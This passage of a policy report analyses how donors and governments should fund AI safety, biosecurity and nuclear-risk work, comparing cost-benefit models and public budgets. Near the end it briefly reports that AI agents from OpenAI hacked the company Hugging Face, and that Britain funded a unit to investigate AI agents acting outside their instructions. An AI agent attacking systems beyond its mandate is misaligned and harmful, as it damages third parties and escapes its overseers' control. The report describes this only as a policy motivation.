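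His example is more extreme than a rise from $1.8 billion to $6 billion, but it may be realistic for a small charity that new donors are likely to discover. Kaufman wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours before its largest funder began supporting it. His advice is therefore most useful to donors who can identify such charities early.

He also listed the ways he could be wrong. Anthropic might fail, its shares might take a long time to reach the market, or its staff might want to fund other things. The first two now look less worrying. A prediction market he cited pointed to a listing around June 2027, and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months earlier, at about five times that valuation. The listing does not resolve his doubt about what the staff will fund.

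Coefficient Giving favours giving early for a different reason: organisations need time to hire, plan and expand. It concludes that money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. Suppose a research group of ten people can grow by at most half each year and still function. If it starts growing now, it will have about 22 people in two years, but if it starts a year from now, it will have 15. Extra money in 2028 could not make up the difference, because the group still could not grow any faster. A donor who pays for the first year's growth therefore gives later donors a larger group to fund.

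This argument is strongest for new groups and training programmes, and weak for grants that an established organisation would simply save. Because Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, an extra dollar it holds might also just sit in an account.

Manifund argues that investment returns, even very large gains on AI shares, will be much smaller than the growth in philanthropy. In the $6 billion example, investments would have to return 83% a year for waiting to break even, which is rare but possible. Anthropic's shareholders earned more than that in the year after Kaufman wrote, if the $300 billion valuation was a fair starting point. But very few donors could have bought those shares, and a reader who replied to Manifund objected that if such gains were easy to foresee, more people would already have bought in.

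### Saving for a critical period

The best argument for saving is that money may be most useful once AI systems can do safety research themselves. At present, even a funder with a billion dollars is limited by the shortage of people to do the work. If AI could do it, a funder could rent computing power and get more research within days. Returns might then diminish much more slowly than they have in fields that depend on scarce specialists.

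In the $6 billion example, the donor would have reason to wait if the cost of a given amount of useful research fell by more than about 60% in two years. Falls of that size are common in computing, but less clearly to be expected in safety research. AI companies might keep their best systems for themselves, and someone would still have to choose the questions and check the answers. The donor's savings may be hard to use if no organisation can do this, which is an argument for spending some of the money earlier to build one.

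Cook and Corlouer studied a similar possibility, which they call a fire alarm. In one version, the funder learns that AGI is six months away and can spend 10% of its money before then. This improved the model's measure of success by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, the improvement was 56%. Cook and Corlouer were surprised that the best spending schedule before the alarm became faster, even though the funder could also spend usefully after it.

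Donors can spread their giving over time. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other teams spread their work over longer periods. A donor could hedge in a similar way by giving most of the money soon and keeping perhaps a fifth for a critical period. The reserve matters more for a large funder, who will run short of good projects this year, than for someone with $5,000.

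Donors who keep their savings in Anthropic shares will have more to give when the field has plenty of money and less when money is scarce, because some of the field's other funding depends on the same shares. Suppose Anthropic's donors supply $4.2 billion of the $6 billion expected in 2028, and the shares lose half their value. If those donors cut their giving in proportion, the field's spending will fall to $3.9 billion, and under logarithmic returns each remaining dollar will do about 50% more good. Donors who saved in other assets will still have money to give at that point.

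One advantage of AI shares is that they should do well if AI advances quickly, which may be when safety work is most urgent. Shares in a broad mix of AI companies and their suppliers would keep much of this advantage without depending on one firm.

### What would change the answer

Several of the uncertain facts will become clearer in 2027. Once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares freely, their donations will show whether they give at close to the rate Ransohoff assumes, and how much goes to AI safety. If the field looks likely to spend less than $2.4 billion in 2028, small donors will have had little reason to hurry. Reports from charities would also help. Extra giving should wait if good groups start turning money away, but not if they are still rejecting good applicants for lack of funds.

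Beliefs about AI timelines also matter. A donor who sees a 30% chance that AI will make their savings useless by 2028 should reduce the value they place on a saved dollar from 40% to 28%. If a donor expects AI to take decades, they can ignore that risk over two years, but they still have to consider how much others will spend.

Waiting could be better if donors used the time to learn how to find much better grants. On the $6 billion forecast, a donor who studied for two years would need to find grants 2.5 times as good to justify the delay. That is plausible for someone who has just become rich and knows nothing about the field, though they could still give a little now through an experienced grantmaker and learn from the results.

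The answer differs for biosecurity and nuclear risk. Biosecurity funding is growing, and if the field's spending doubled in two years, a dollar saved until then at 15% annual interest would be worth 66% of a dollar given now. No comparable increase is coming for nuclear work. If its funding stays flat, the saved dollar would be worth 132% of a dollar given now, which favours waiting. However, specialists have been leaving the field since the MacArthur Foundation withdrew. If replacing an experienced arms-control expert takes ten years, keeping one in the field now is probably worth more than two years of interest.

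## How much should governments spend?

The tests that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution could justify spending $400 billion over ten years to prevent catastrophes, provided the spending cuts the risk by at least 0.06 percentage points. Some economists argue for spending around a tenth of national income every year to make AI safe. Those larger figures rest on weaker assumptions, and one of them seems to contain a unit error.

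### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money that government agencies assign to preventing one expected death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for their lives.

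Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they pay for products such as smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, because employers have to pay more for dangerous work. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a central value of $11.8 million and a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

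### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a programme that would cost the United States $400 billion over ten years. About $176 billion would continue the biodefence plans in the 2023 federal budget for a decade. Another $122 billion would build and run a network that searches waterways and wastewater for genetic traces of new pathogens. Work on nuclear risk and AI would get up to $10 billion each. These items add up to about $320 billion, so the total leaves room for overruns.

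They assume that the programme would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population of at most 9 billion, so each American's risk of death would fall by at least five-ninths of 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | Assumed | 0.1 percentage points |
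| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 × 5/9 | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Benefit ÷ cost | $646 billion ÷ $400 billion | 1.6 |

Several of these choices make the programme harder to justify. The $7 million is the lowest value in the official range, and 7% a year is the highest discount rate in federal guidance for agencies. The calculation also assumes the government pays the whole cost at the start and the benefit comes only at the end of the decade. It leaves out foreign lives and smaller disasters. Americans already alive in 2025 would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, so the programme would pass the cost-benefit test even without counting people born later.

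Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which raises the ratio from 1.6 to about 8. Using the central value of $11.8 million per life raises it to about 14, and a discount rate of 3% raises it to just over 20. The last two changes use standard official figures, but the first, which has the largest effect, is their own judgment.

### How much would the programme achieve?

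To make a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk plausible, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They claim the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. They call this a low bar and admit they do not fully defend the claim.

On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.06 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the 1.85% risk per decade that they derive from Ord's estimates. It is much bolder to claim a cut of 0.5 points, which would be more than a quarter of the risk.

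The list of costs makes the bolder claim harder to believe. About 94% of the itemised money is for biological threats, but Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 3% per century, or 0.3% per decade. Halving that would remove 0.15 percentage points. To remove the other 0.35, the $20 billion for nuclear risk and AI would have to cut those two risks by more than a fifth. Pandemic prevention could account for more of the reduction, since Ord's figure covers only existential catastrophes.

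Shulman and Thornley have a better argument for the biological part of the programme because it doesn't depend on forecasting unprecedented events. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, or a 1% chance each year, so the measures would need to prevent one in five. This argument justifies most of the programme even to someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely.

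The AI part costs so little that it needs to achieve very little to be worthwhile. At the cautious values, $10 billion pays for itself if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, which is about 1/700 of Ord's estimate of the risk from AI over a decade. If Ord's estimate is ten times too high, the spending would need to remove about 1/70 of the actual risk.

### Jones's model of spending on AI

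In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) arrives at much larger sums for AI alone. Jones starts from COVID-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of people in the United States. The country gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response, mostly because people cut back their activity. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as great.

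At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger will come in the next 10 to 20 years, a country could reasonably spend 5–10% of its income each year to remove it. It should spend less if the money would remove only part of the risk.

Jones turns this into an equation for the best share of income to spend, s:

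s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, about 180 for an average American. The term η measures how effectively spending reduces this risk. If η is 0.01, spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. With a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of income.

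The full model allows η and δ to change as spending rises. In its baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The next table gives Jones's estimate of the best level of spending when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
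|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is avoidable | 20.8% | 0.39% |

The best amount to spend is lower if safety work is much less effective, because the money is better used elsewhere, and somewhat lower if the work is much more effective, because a smaller budget is enough. If spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the avoidable risk, the best amount would be zero.

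Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. He counted only people alive now in these simulations. When he also gave weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the average rose to 18.4%. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said that he could not name the right figure but that it was far above current spending (Gilson, 2026).

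#### A problem with the units

The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own starting point. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per American. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

The reason seems to be that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as only one. If all ten years count, the best amount to spend is zero in the baseline and probably in most of the simulations. The 15.8% figure would be right for an initial risk of 10%, not 1%.

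Governments may still have reason to spend something, because the baseline also assumes that safety work is very inefficient. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would cut the risk by less than 0.005 points. Shulman and Thornley assume a cut more than 20 times as large for the same money. If AI safety work were as effective as they assume their whole programme to be, the corrected model would support spending a little over 1% of GDP a year. Jones's headline figure could therefore still be right, but only if spending reduces risk far more than he assumes, and nobody has measured whether it does.

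### How much risk is faster growth worth?

A third approach compares the danger of AI with its economic benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who cares about everyone's welfare. The planner can allow an AI that would take over the economy and raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but might kill everyone immediately. In the paper's main case, the planner should allow the AI only if p(doom), slang for the probability that AI ends humanity, is at most 0.28%.

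The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At 1.5, the value used in the main case, there is a limit to how much good consumption can do. The tolerable risk rises to 45% at a coefficient of 1, where there is no such limit, and falls to about 0.001% at 2.

Even the 0.28% depends on a questionable assumption about how much people need to survive. The tables imply that Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum, roughly as if a person could live on a dollar a year. People are then already close to the maximum wellbeing the model allows, so growth can add almost nothing. If survival took $1,000 a year, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 9%.

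Growiec and Prettner also calculate the most the planner would pay for safety if AI development could not be stopped. With the coefficient set at 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, this figure is for a guarantee that the risk would be removed, which nobody can offer. Unlike Jones's model, the calculation doesn't include how much safety a given sum would buy.

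### Do ordinary values apply to extinction?

Studies of wages and smoke alarms cover small risks, often around one in 10,000 a year. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size would, at the same rate, have to pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk, and few people have that much. The amount people will pay per unit of risk must therefore fall as the risk they avoid gets larger.

This objection hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would lower each American's risk by about one in 18,000 a year at a cost of about $120 a year. Both amounts are ordinary, even though the event itself is extraordinary. The objection matters more for Growiec and Prettner, whose planner gives up most of what people consume.

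Governments also have reasons to value this kind of safety more highly. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended higher values for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, since dying of cancer is usually worse. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same applies to dying in a nuclear winter or a pandemic. Growiec and Prettner add that people may accept risks to their own lives partly because their children would survive them, which would not happen in an extinction.

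The programme does less well under another official measure, the value of a year of life in full health, which health economists often use. A value of $100,000 is roughly the traditional American threshold of $50,000 updated for inflation and growth since the 1990s. At that value, the cut of 0.1 points is worth $412 billion, so the programme only just passes. At $50,000, the cut would be worth about $206 billion and the programme would fail as a whole, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still pass.

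### Could governments use so much money?

According to Gilson, 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude; 2025) puts worldwide AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. On that basis, Jones's analysis implies that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The $100 million estimate looks too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. Even so, $310 billion is about 170 times what private funders may commit in 2026.

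No research field could grow that fast. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including computing power, $310 billion would pay for 620,000 people, but McAleese counted only about 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025. Most of the new staff would have no experience and nobody to supervise them, and the average project would be much worse than today's.

But governments can also reduce risk by giving up economic output, not just by hiring researchers. Most of what the United States "spent" on COVID-19 was output that people gave up by staying at home. If governments delayed a dangerous AI system and this lowered GDP by 1%, that would also count as spending 1% of GDP. Figures as large as Jones's make more sense as a limit on how much growth to give up for safety than as a research budget. Jones also suggests taxing GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, and spending the revenue on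 safety research.

Shulman and Thornley's programme is much easier to carry out. Its AI budget averages $1 billion a year, enough for 2,000 people at $500,000 each. That is nearly twice the workforce McAleese counted, but the field could plausibly grow to that size within a few years. The larger sums for biosecurity would pay mainly for things governments know how to buy, such as protective equipment, vaccine development and monitoring stations.

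### Should policy count future generations?

Shulman and Thornley want governments to set spending on existential risk reduction according to what present citizens would pay for their own safety. Many supporters of such spending are longtermists, who give great weight to how humanity's long-run future goes. Voters would remove a government that acted on this view alone, because for tiny reductions in existential risk it could raise taxes on consumption, cut pensions and medical care, and pay scientists to abandon risky fields.

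They argue that such a policy would also gain little, because most of the best ways to reduce existential risk pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Adopting one measure also makes the others less valuable. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of ending humanity's prospects if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research halves the first chance, and early detection halves the second. Either measure alone reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second reduces it by only another 0.25.

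The best reply is that a small remaining risk still matters greatly to anyone who cares about future generations. After both measures, the risk in the example is 0.25%. Suppose a third measure would halve it again for $1 trillion. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, that reduction is worth about $800 billion to Americans, so the measure would fail under their policy. A longtermist would accept it even at many times the price. Shulman and Thornley could answer that several countries might share the cost, and they argue that international agreements would let more measures pass. But some measures that would protect future people will always cost too much to pass, even with these changes.

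Refuges to help civilisation recover have almost no value under a test based on present citizens' safety. Shulman and Thornley propose also counting what citizens would pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

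The $5 is only an illustration, but people's views on extinction can change. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. That rose to 50% when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were told to suppose that future life would be much better than today.

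Shulman and Thornley think longtermists may try to persuade the public but should not lobby governments, even in private, to spend more than the public is willing to pay. They think longtermists owe this restraint to their fellow citizens, and that without it people would fear longtermists and shut them out of policy. Longtermists can object that other groups lobby for more than the average voter would pay, and that future people have no other advocates. The disagreement has little effect on what to ask for today, because governments have yet to fund many measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it does affect which risks to prioritize. Nuclear war is far more likely to kill billions than to end humanity's prospects, so a government that counts only present citizens would spend relatively more on preventing it than a longtermist government, which would shift money towards AI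 and pandemics.

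## What do public funders pay for, and what persuades them?

Private donors now spend far more on AI safety than governments do, but governments still provide most of the money for preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Much of that public money goes to smaller dangers. Governments have been most willing to pay for prevention when specialists had a workable plan and officials could justify the spending on national security grounds.

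### Budgets for AI

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI systems and studies how to make them safer. The British science department planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its existing work (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends this over three years, its budget will rise by two-thirds, to £100 million a year.

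The Alignment Project, which the institute created in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also funds speculative science. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million over several years, aims to develop AI systems whose safety can be checked by mathematical proof.

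The American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now has a longer name that includes "Super Intelligence". It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (ABC News, 2026). FedScoop reports that this sum has not changed in three years. In its 2026 budget, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but no more than $10 million for CAISI, according to the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

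The administration requested $28 million for CAISI in 2027, up from $11 million, in a budget that would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. A House bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Such laws usually only authorise spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately.

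The US National Science Foundation (NSF) mostly funds university research. In 2023 it opened a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, and Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures provided part of the money. The full $20 million equalled about 0.2% of one year's NSF budget.

The British institute and CAISI together have about $90 million a year, a twentieth of what private funders may commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed more in August 2026 alone than DSIT had planned to give the British institute over four years.

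### Budgets for biological and nuclear risk

The US Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests that would otherwise have too small a market. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership, funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. In nuclear security, the US energy and defence departments pay to secure dangerous material and stop weapons from spreading, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites.

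The table gives round figures from about 2024 for these bodies and for the NSF, and the newer figures above for the rest. The last column contains rough judgments based on the kind of work each body does.

| Public funder | Budget | Share that plausibly bears on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, before the extra £120 million | 60–80% |
| The Alignment Project | £27 million in its first round | Nearly all |
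| ARIA | £220 million in 2026/27 | 5–10% |
| CAISI | $10 million a year | About half |
| NSF | About $9 billion a year | Under 1% |
| BARDA | About $1 billion a year | 10–20% |
| CEPI | $3.5 billion planned for 2022–26 | 30–50% |
| UK National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Over half |
| US nuclear threat reduction | Nearly $3 billion a year | 5–10% |
| IAEA | A little over €400 million a year | 5–10% |

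BARDA's share is low because much of its work concerns anthrax, burns and radiation sickness. An anthrax attack could kill thousands of people, but the disease rarely spreads between people. CEPI's share is higher because it develops methods for quickly making vaccines against new viruses, which would also help against engineered ones.

Nuclear threat reduction mainly keeps bombs and nuclear material away from terrorists and from states without nuclear weapons. A terrorist bomb could destroy the centre of a city, but a war that caused a nuclear winter would most likely involve the United States and Russia, whose arsenals the IAEA doesn't inspect. Preventing new nuclear states still helps, because each one adds another way for a nuclear war to start.

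On these estimates, BARDA and CEPI together spend roughly $300 million to $550 million a year on work relevant to the worst pandemics, only two to four times the $150 million that Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity partway through 2026. Private money would seem hardly to matter if compared with BARDA's and CEPI's full budgets.

Spending on pathogen surveillance is particularly small compared with Shulman and Thornley's proposal. The British initiative sets aside £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures together, while the detection network they propose for the United States would cost about $12 billion a year.

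### Tools other than research grants

Governments can employ experts directly. The British institute is a directorate of the science department, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, so its staff can advise ministers without bidding for a contract. It also makes grants to outsiders. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with awards of up to £200,000. Expertise inside government takes time to build and is easy to lose. CAISI's director left within days of his appointment in April 2026, his replacement resigned a few months later, and the centre has stopped publishing its research.

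Who such a body answers to also matters. Officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House might alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

Governments can also be customers. The British government's autumn 2026 Budget included £80 million for buying research and development from British companies, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. Such purchases can give a company its first large customer. To reduce catastrophic risk, a government could order protective masks or air-cleaning equipment before anyone else wants them in large numbers.

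An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if someone makes one that meets a stated standard. Suppose an antiviral drug would cost $300 million to develop and has a 30% chance of working. If a company would earn $500 million from a drug that works, its expected earnings are $150 million, so it won't try. A government promise that raised the earnings from a working drug to $1.2 billion would raise expected earnings to $360 million, enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The government would pay nothing if the drug failed.

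Prizes work in a similar way, except that the winner gets a fixed sum instead of sales. The British Budget has £15 million for an AI challenge prize, which will focus on healthcare at first. Both tools need a test that everyone accepts, so they suit vaccines better than AI alignment. A trial can show whether a vaccine protects people, but nobody can yet test whether a method will keep a much more capable AI system under control. A prize could still reward narrower results, such as finding a fault that an examiner has hidden in a model.

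Governments can attach conditions to money they already spend, which is often cheaper than spending more. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rule cost the government very little, but it did not apply to buyers who took no federal money. It was also easy to reverse, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

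### Why voters give little credit for prevention

The best-known evidence on why governments underspend comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending with votes in the 3,141 American counties at presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief from spending on preparedness. Relief was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for ruined crops, while preparedness included flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake plans. They counted preparedness spending over the three years before each election.

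Some counties always favour one party, and some elections go badly for the president's party everywhere. Healy and Malhotra remove both effects and, in essence, test whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when that county received more money than usual.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending but, on average, not for preparedness spending. Yet each dollar spent on preparedness prevented an average of more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total, while relief spending did not reduce future damage.

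Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons. Relief often arrives as a payment to a particular person, while a flood wall protects everyone. Journalists film rescues more readily than building work. A disaster may come years after the president who prepared for it has left office, and even then nobody can see how bad the damage would otherwise have been. Voters may also care little about the future.

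Voters' impatience alone cannot explain the result, because nearly half the benefit of preparedness arrives within one election cycle. Voters must also fail to notice the benefit or connect it with the president. That explanation is more hopeful, since politicians can make the benefit more visible. Presidents may also have sent money to places where they already expected to gain or lose votes, and county averages can't fully rule this out.

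The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness and could win votes by acting on it. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because people may support preparedness and still not notice when a president pays for it.

The problem is likely to be worse for existential risk, because politicians who want flood defences can point to the last flood. The $15 return doesn't apply to existential risk either, since it is based on damage that researchers could measure.

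The political scientist Daniel Drezner adds that few interest groups form around such distant dangers, so the few people willing to spend money can have an outsized influence on policy. He dislikes how some of them have used that influence, and wants more foundations to fund other thinking on the subject. His argument implies that a modest sum might change how a large public budget is spent.

### The Nunn-Lugar programme

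The most impressive example is from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, had been funding research on nuclear security, including a Harvard study of what might happen to the weapons if central control failed. Ashton Carter, a future US secretary of defense, was on the study team.

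That autumn Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed using up to $1 billion of the defence budget to help the Soviet Union. They withdrew the plan in mid-November because Congress was hostile to foreign aid. On 19 November Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, met Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar, together with Carter and other specialists. Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited colleagues to a breakfast at which Carter presented the Harvard findings. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower measure that let the government spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons.

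The programme later helped deactivate more than 7,500 nuclear warheads. It also helped Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine remove all the nuclear weapons they had inherited.

Carnegie deserves only part of the credit for this. Nunn was already looking for a way to act, and the failed coup in Moscow that August had made the danger obvious. But the research was ready when the senators needed it, and it helped them present the spending as protection for Americans instead of charity for a former enemy. If Carnegie's support raised the chance of the law passing by only ten percentage points, it added an expected $40 million in public funding in the first year alone. That would compare well with almost any direct grant the foundation could have made.

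### The British institute and its American counterpart

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. At first the taskforce was meant both to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and to promote safety. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race towards "God-like AI".

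Under Hogarth, the taskforce focused on testing for dangerous capabilities. It recruited researchers from leading AI companies and worked with donor-funded groups, including the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which is now the testing organisation METR. In November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The government had promised the £100 million before it appointed Hogarth, so he and the staff he hired can't take credit for the original sum, but they influenced what it paid for. This is good evidence that a few people in the right public jobs can redirect a large budget. Donors contributed less directly, by supporting groups that already knew how to test AI systems when the government suddenly wanted to.

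Efforts to raise CAISI's budget have so far achieved less. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, led a letter from two dozen organisations and companies asking for more money for NIST. Congress then increased NIST's budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but according to Gates and Szakal's figures, about 96% of the increase went to projects that members of Congress had chosen, many of them for their own communities. Without those projects, NIST's budget rose by only 2%, and its laboratory programmes shrank.

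The case for CAISI rarely mentions extinction. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for full funding to preserve America's edge in AI. The administration's request lists American dominance over foreign competitors and the study of Chinese models alongside tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. These aims may persuade people who would ignore a warning about human extinction. But a centre that has to justify its budget by promoting American dominance has less reason to publish findings that might slow American companies.

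A frightening event helps too, but may not be enough. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. At a hearing that week the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte cited the attack as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. Yet he had recently withdrawn his own amendment to give CAISI $100 million, because nobody could say exactly what it would need. Nunn and Lugar had a crisis and a detailed plan at the same time. A donor could cheaply fund someone to work out, post by post, what CAISI could do with $100 million.

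In response to the same worries, the British government's Budget gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate AI agents that act outside their instructions, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Industry has also lobbied for larger safety budgets. In Britain, techUK had asked for more funding for the AI Security Institute, and in the United States, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

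### Does private money draw in public money or replace it?

A gift of $10 million raises total spending by $15 million if it persuades a government to add $5 million, but by only $4 million if the government responds by cutting $6 million. Economists have mostly studied influence in the other direction, asking whether government grants reduce private giving. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money attracts £2 from private sources and produces £8 of net benefit. But these are averages across British research, where the private money comes largely from businesses, and they don't show how governments respond to donors.

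CEPI is one of the better examples of private money attracting public money. It started in 2017 with $460 million. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British health foundation, supplied about $200 million of that, and the governments of Germany, Japan and Norway supplied most of the rest. Governments later gave much more. COVID-19 caused much of that increase, but it helped that CEPI already existed to receive the money.

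A similar partnership tested the advance purchase commitment. With support from the Gates Foundation, researchers at the Center for Global Development worked out how one might operate. In 2009 five governments and the foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, with $50 million, or about 3%, coming from the foundation. Some of the governments would no doubt have spent the money on other health aid, so the gain was smaller than the ratio suggests.

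A public body attracted private money for the Alignment Project, which combines funding from governments, companies and philanthropists. OpenAI gave $7.5 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts this at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the first round. If OpenAI would otherwise have funded outside researchers itself, total funding for alignment research rose by less than £5.6 million. OpenAI is also helping to pay for a programme run by the institute that tests its models.

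The same question arises with the up to £200 million in AI model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The credits could be worth twice the lab's £100 million of public funding. But providing them costs the companies less than £200 million, and the lab may come to depend on products whose price and availability it cannot control.

When the MacArthur Foundation withdrew from nuclear philanthropy, government programmes did not take over its role of supporting independent specialists. This is some evidence against the claim that governments will step in if donors leave. Governments rarely want to pay for outsiders who criticise their policies, so private funding for such critics probably replaces very little public money.

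Donors can also displace public work by hiring away the people who do it. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist of the British institute. If he and others can do more at Resolution than they could in government, the field gains. But the institute cannot easily match private salaries, and its budget achieves less with each senior researcher it loses.

Donations are most likely to replace public money when they pay the running costs of something a government already does. If a donor offered to double CAISI's $10 million, Congress would have less reason to approve the $28 million request. A pledge that took effect only after Congress approved the request would avoid this and give CAISI's supporters another argument for the increase.

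## When does a person's work do more than their donations?

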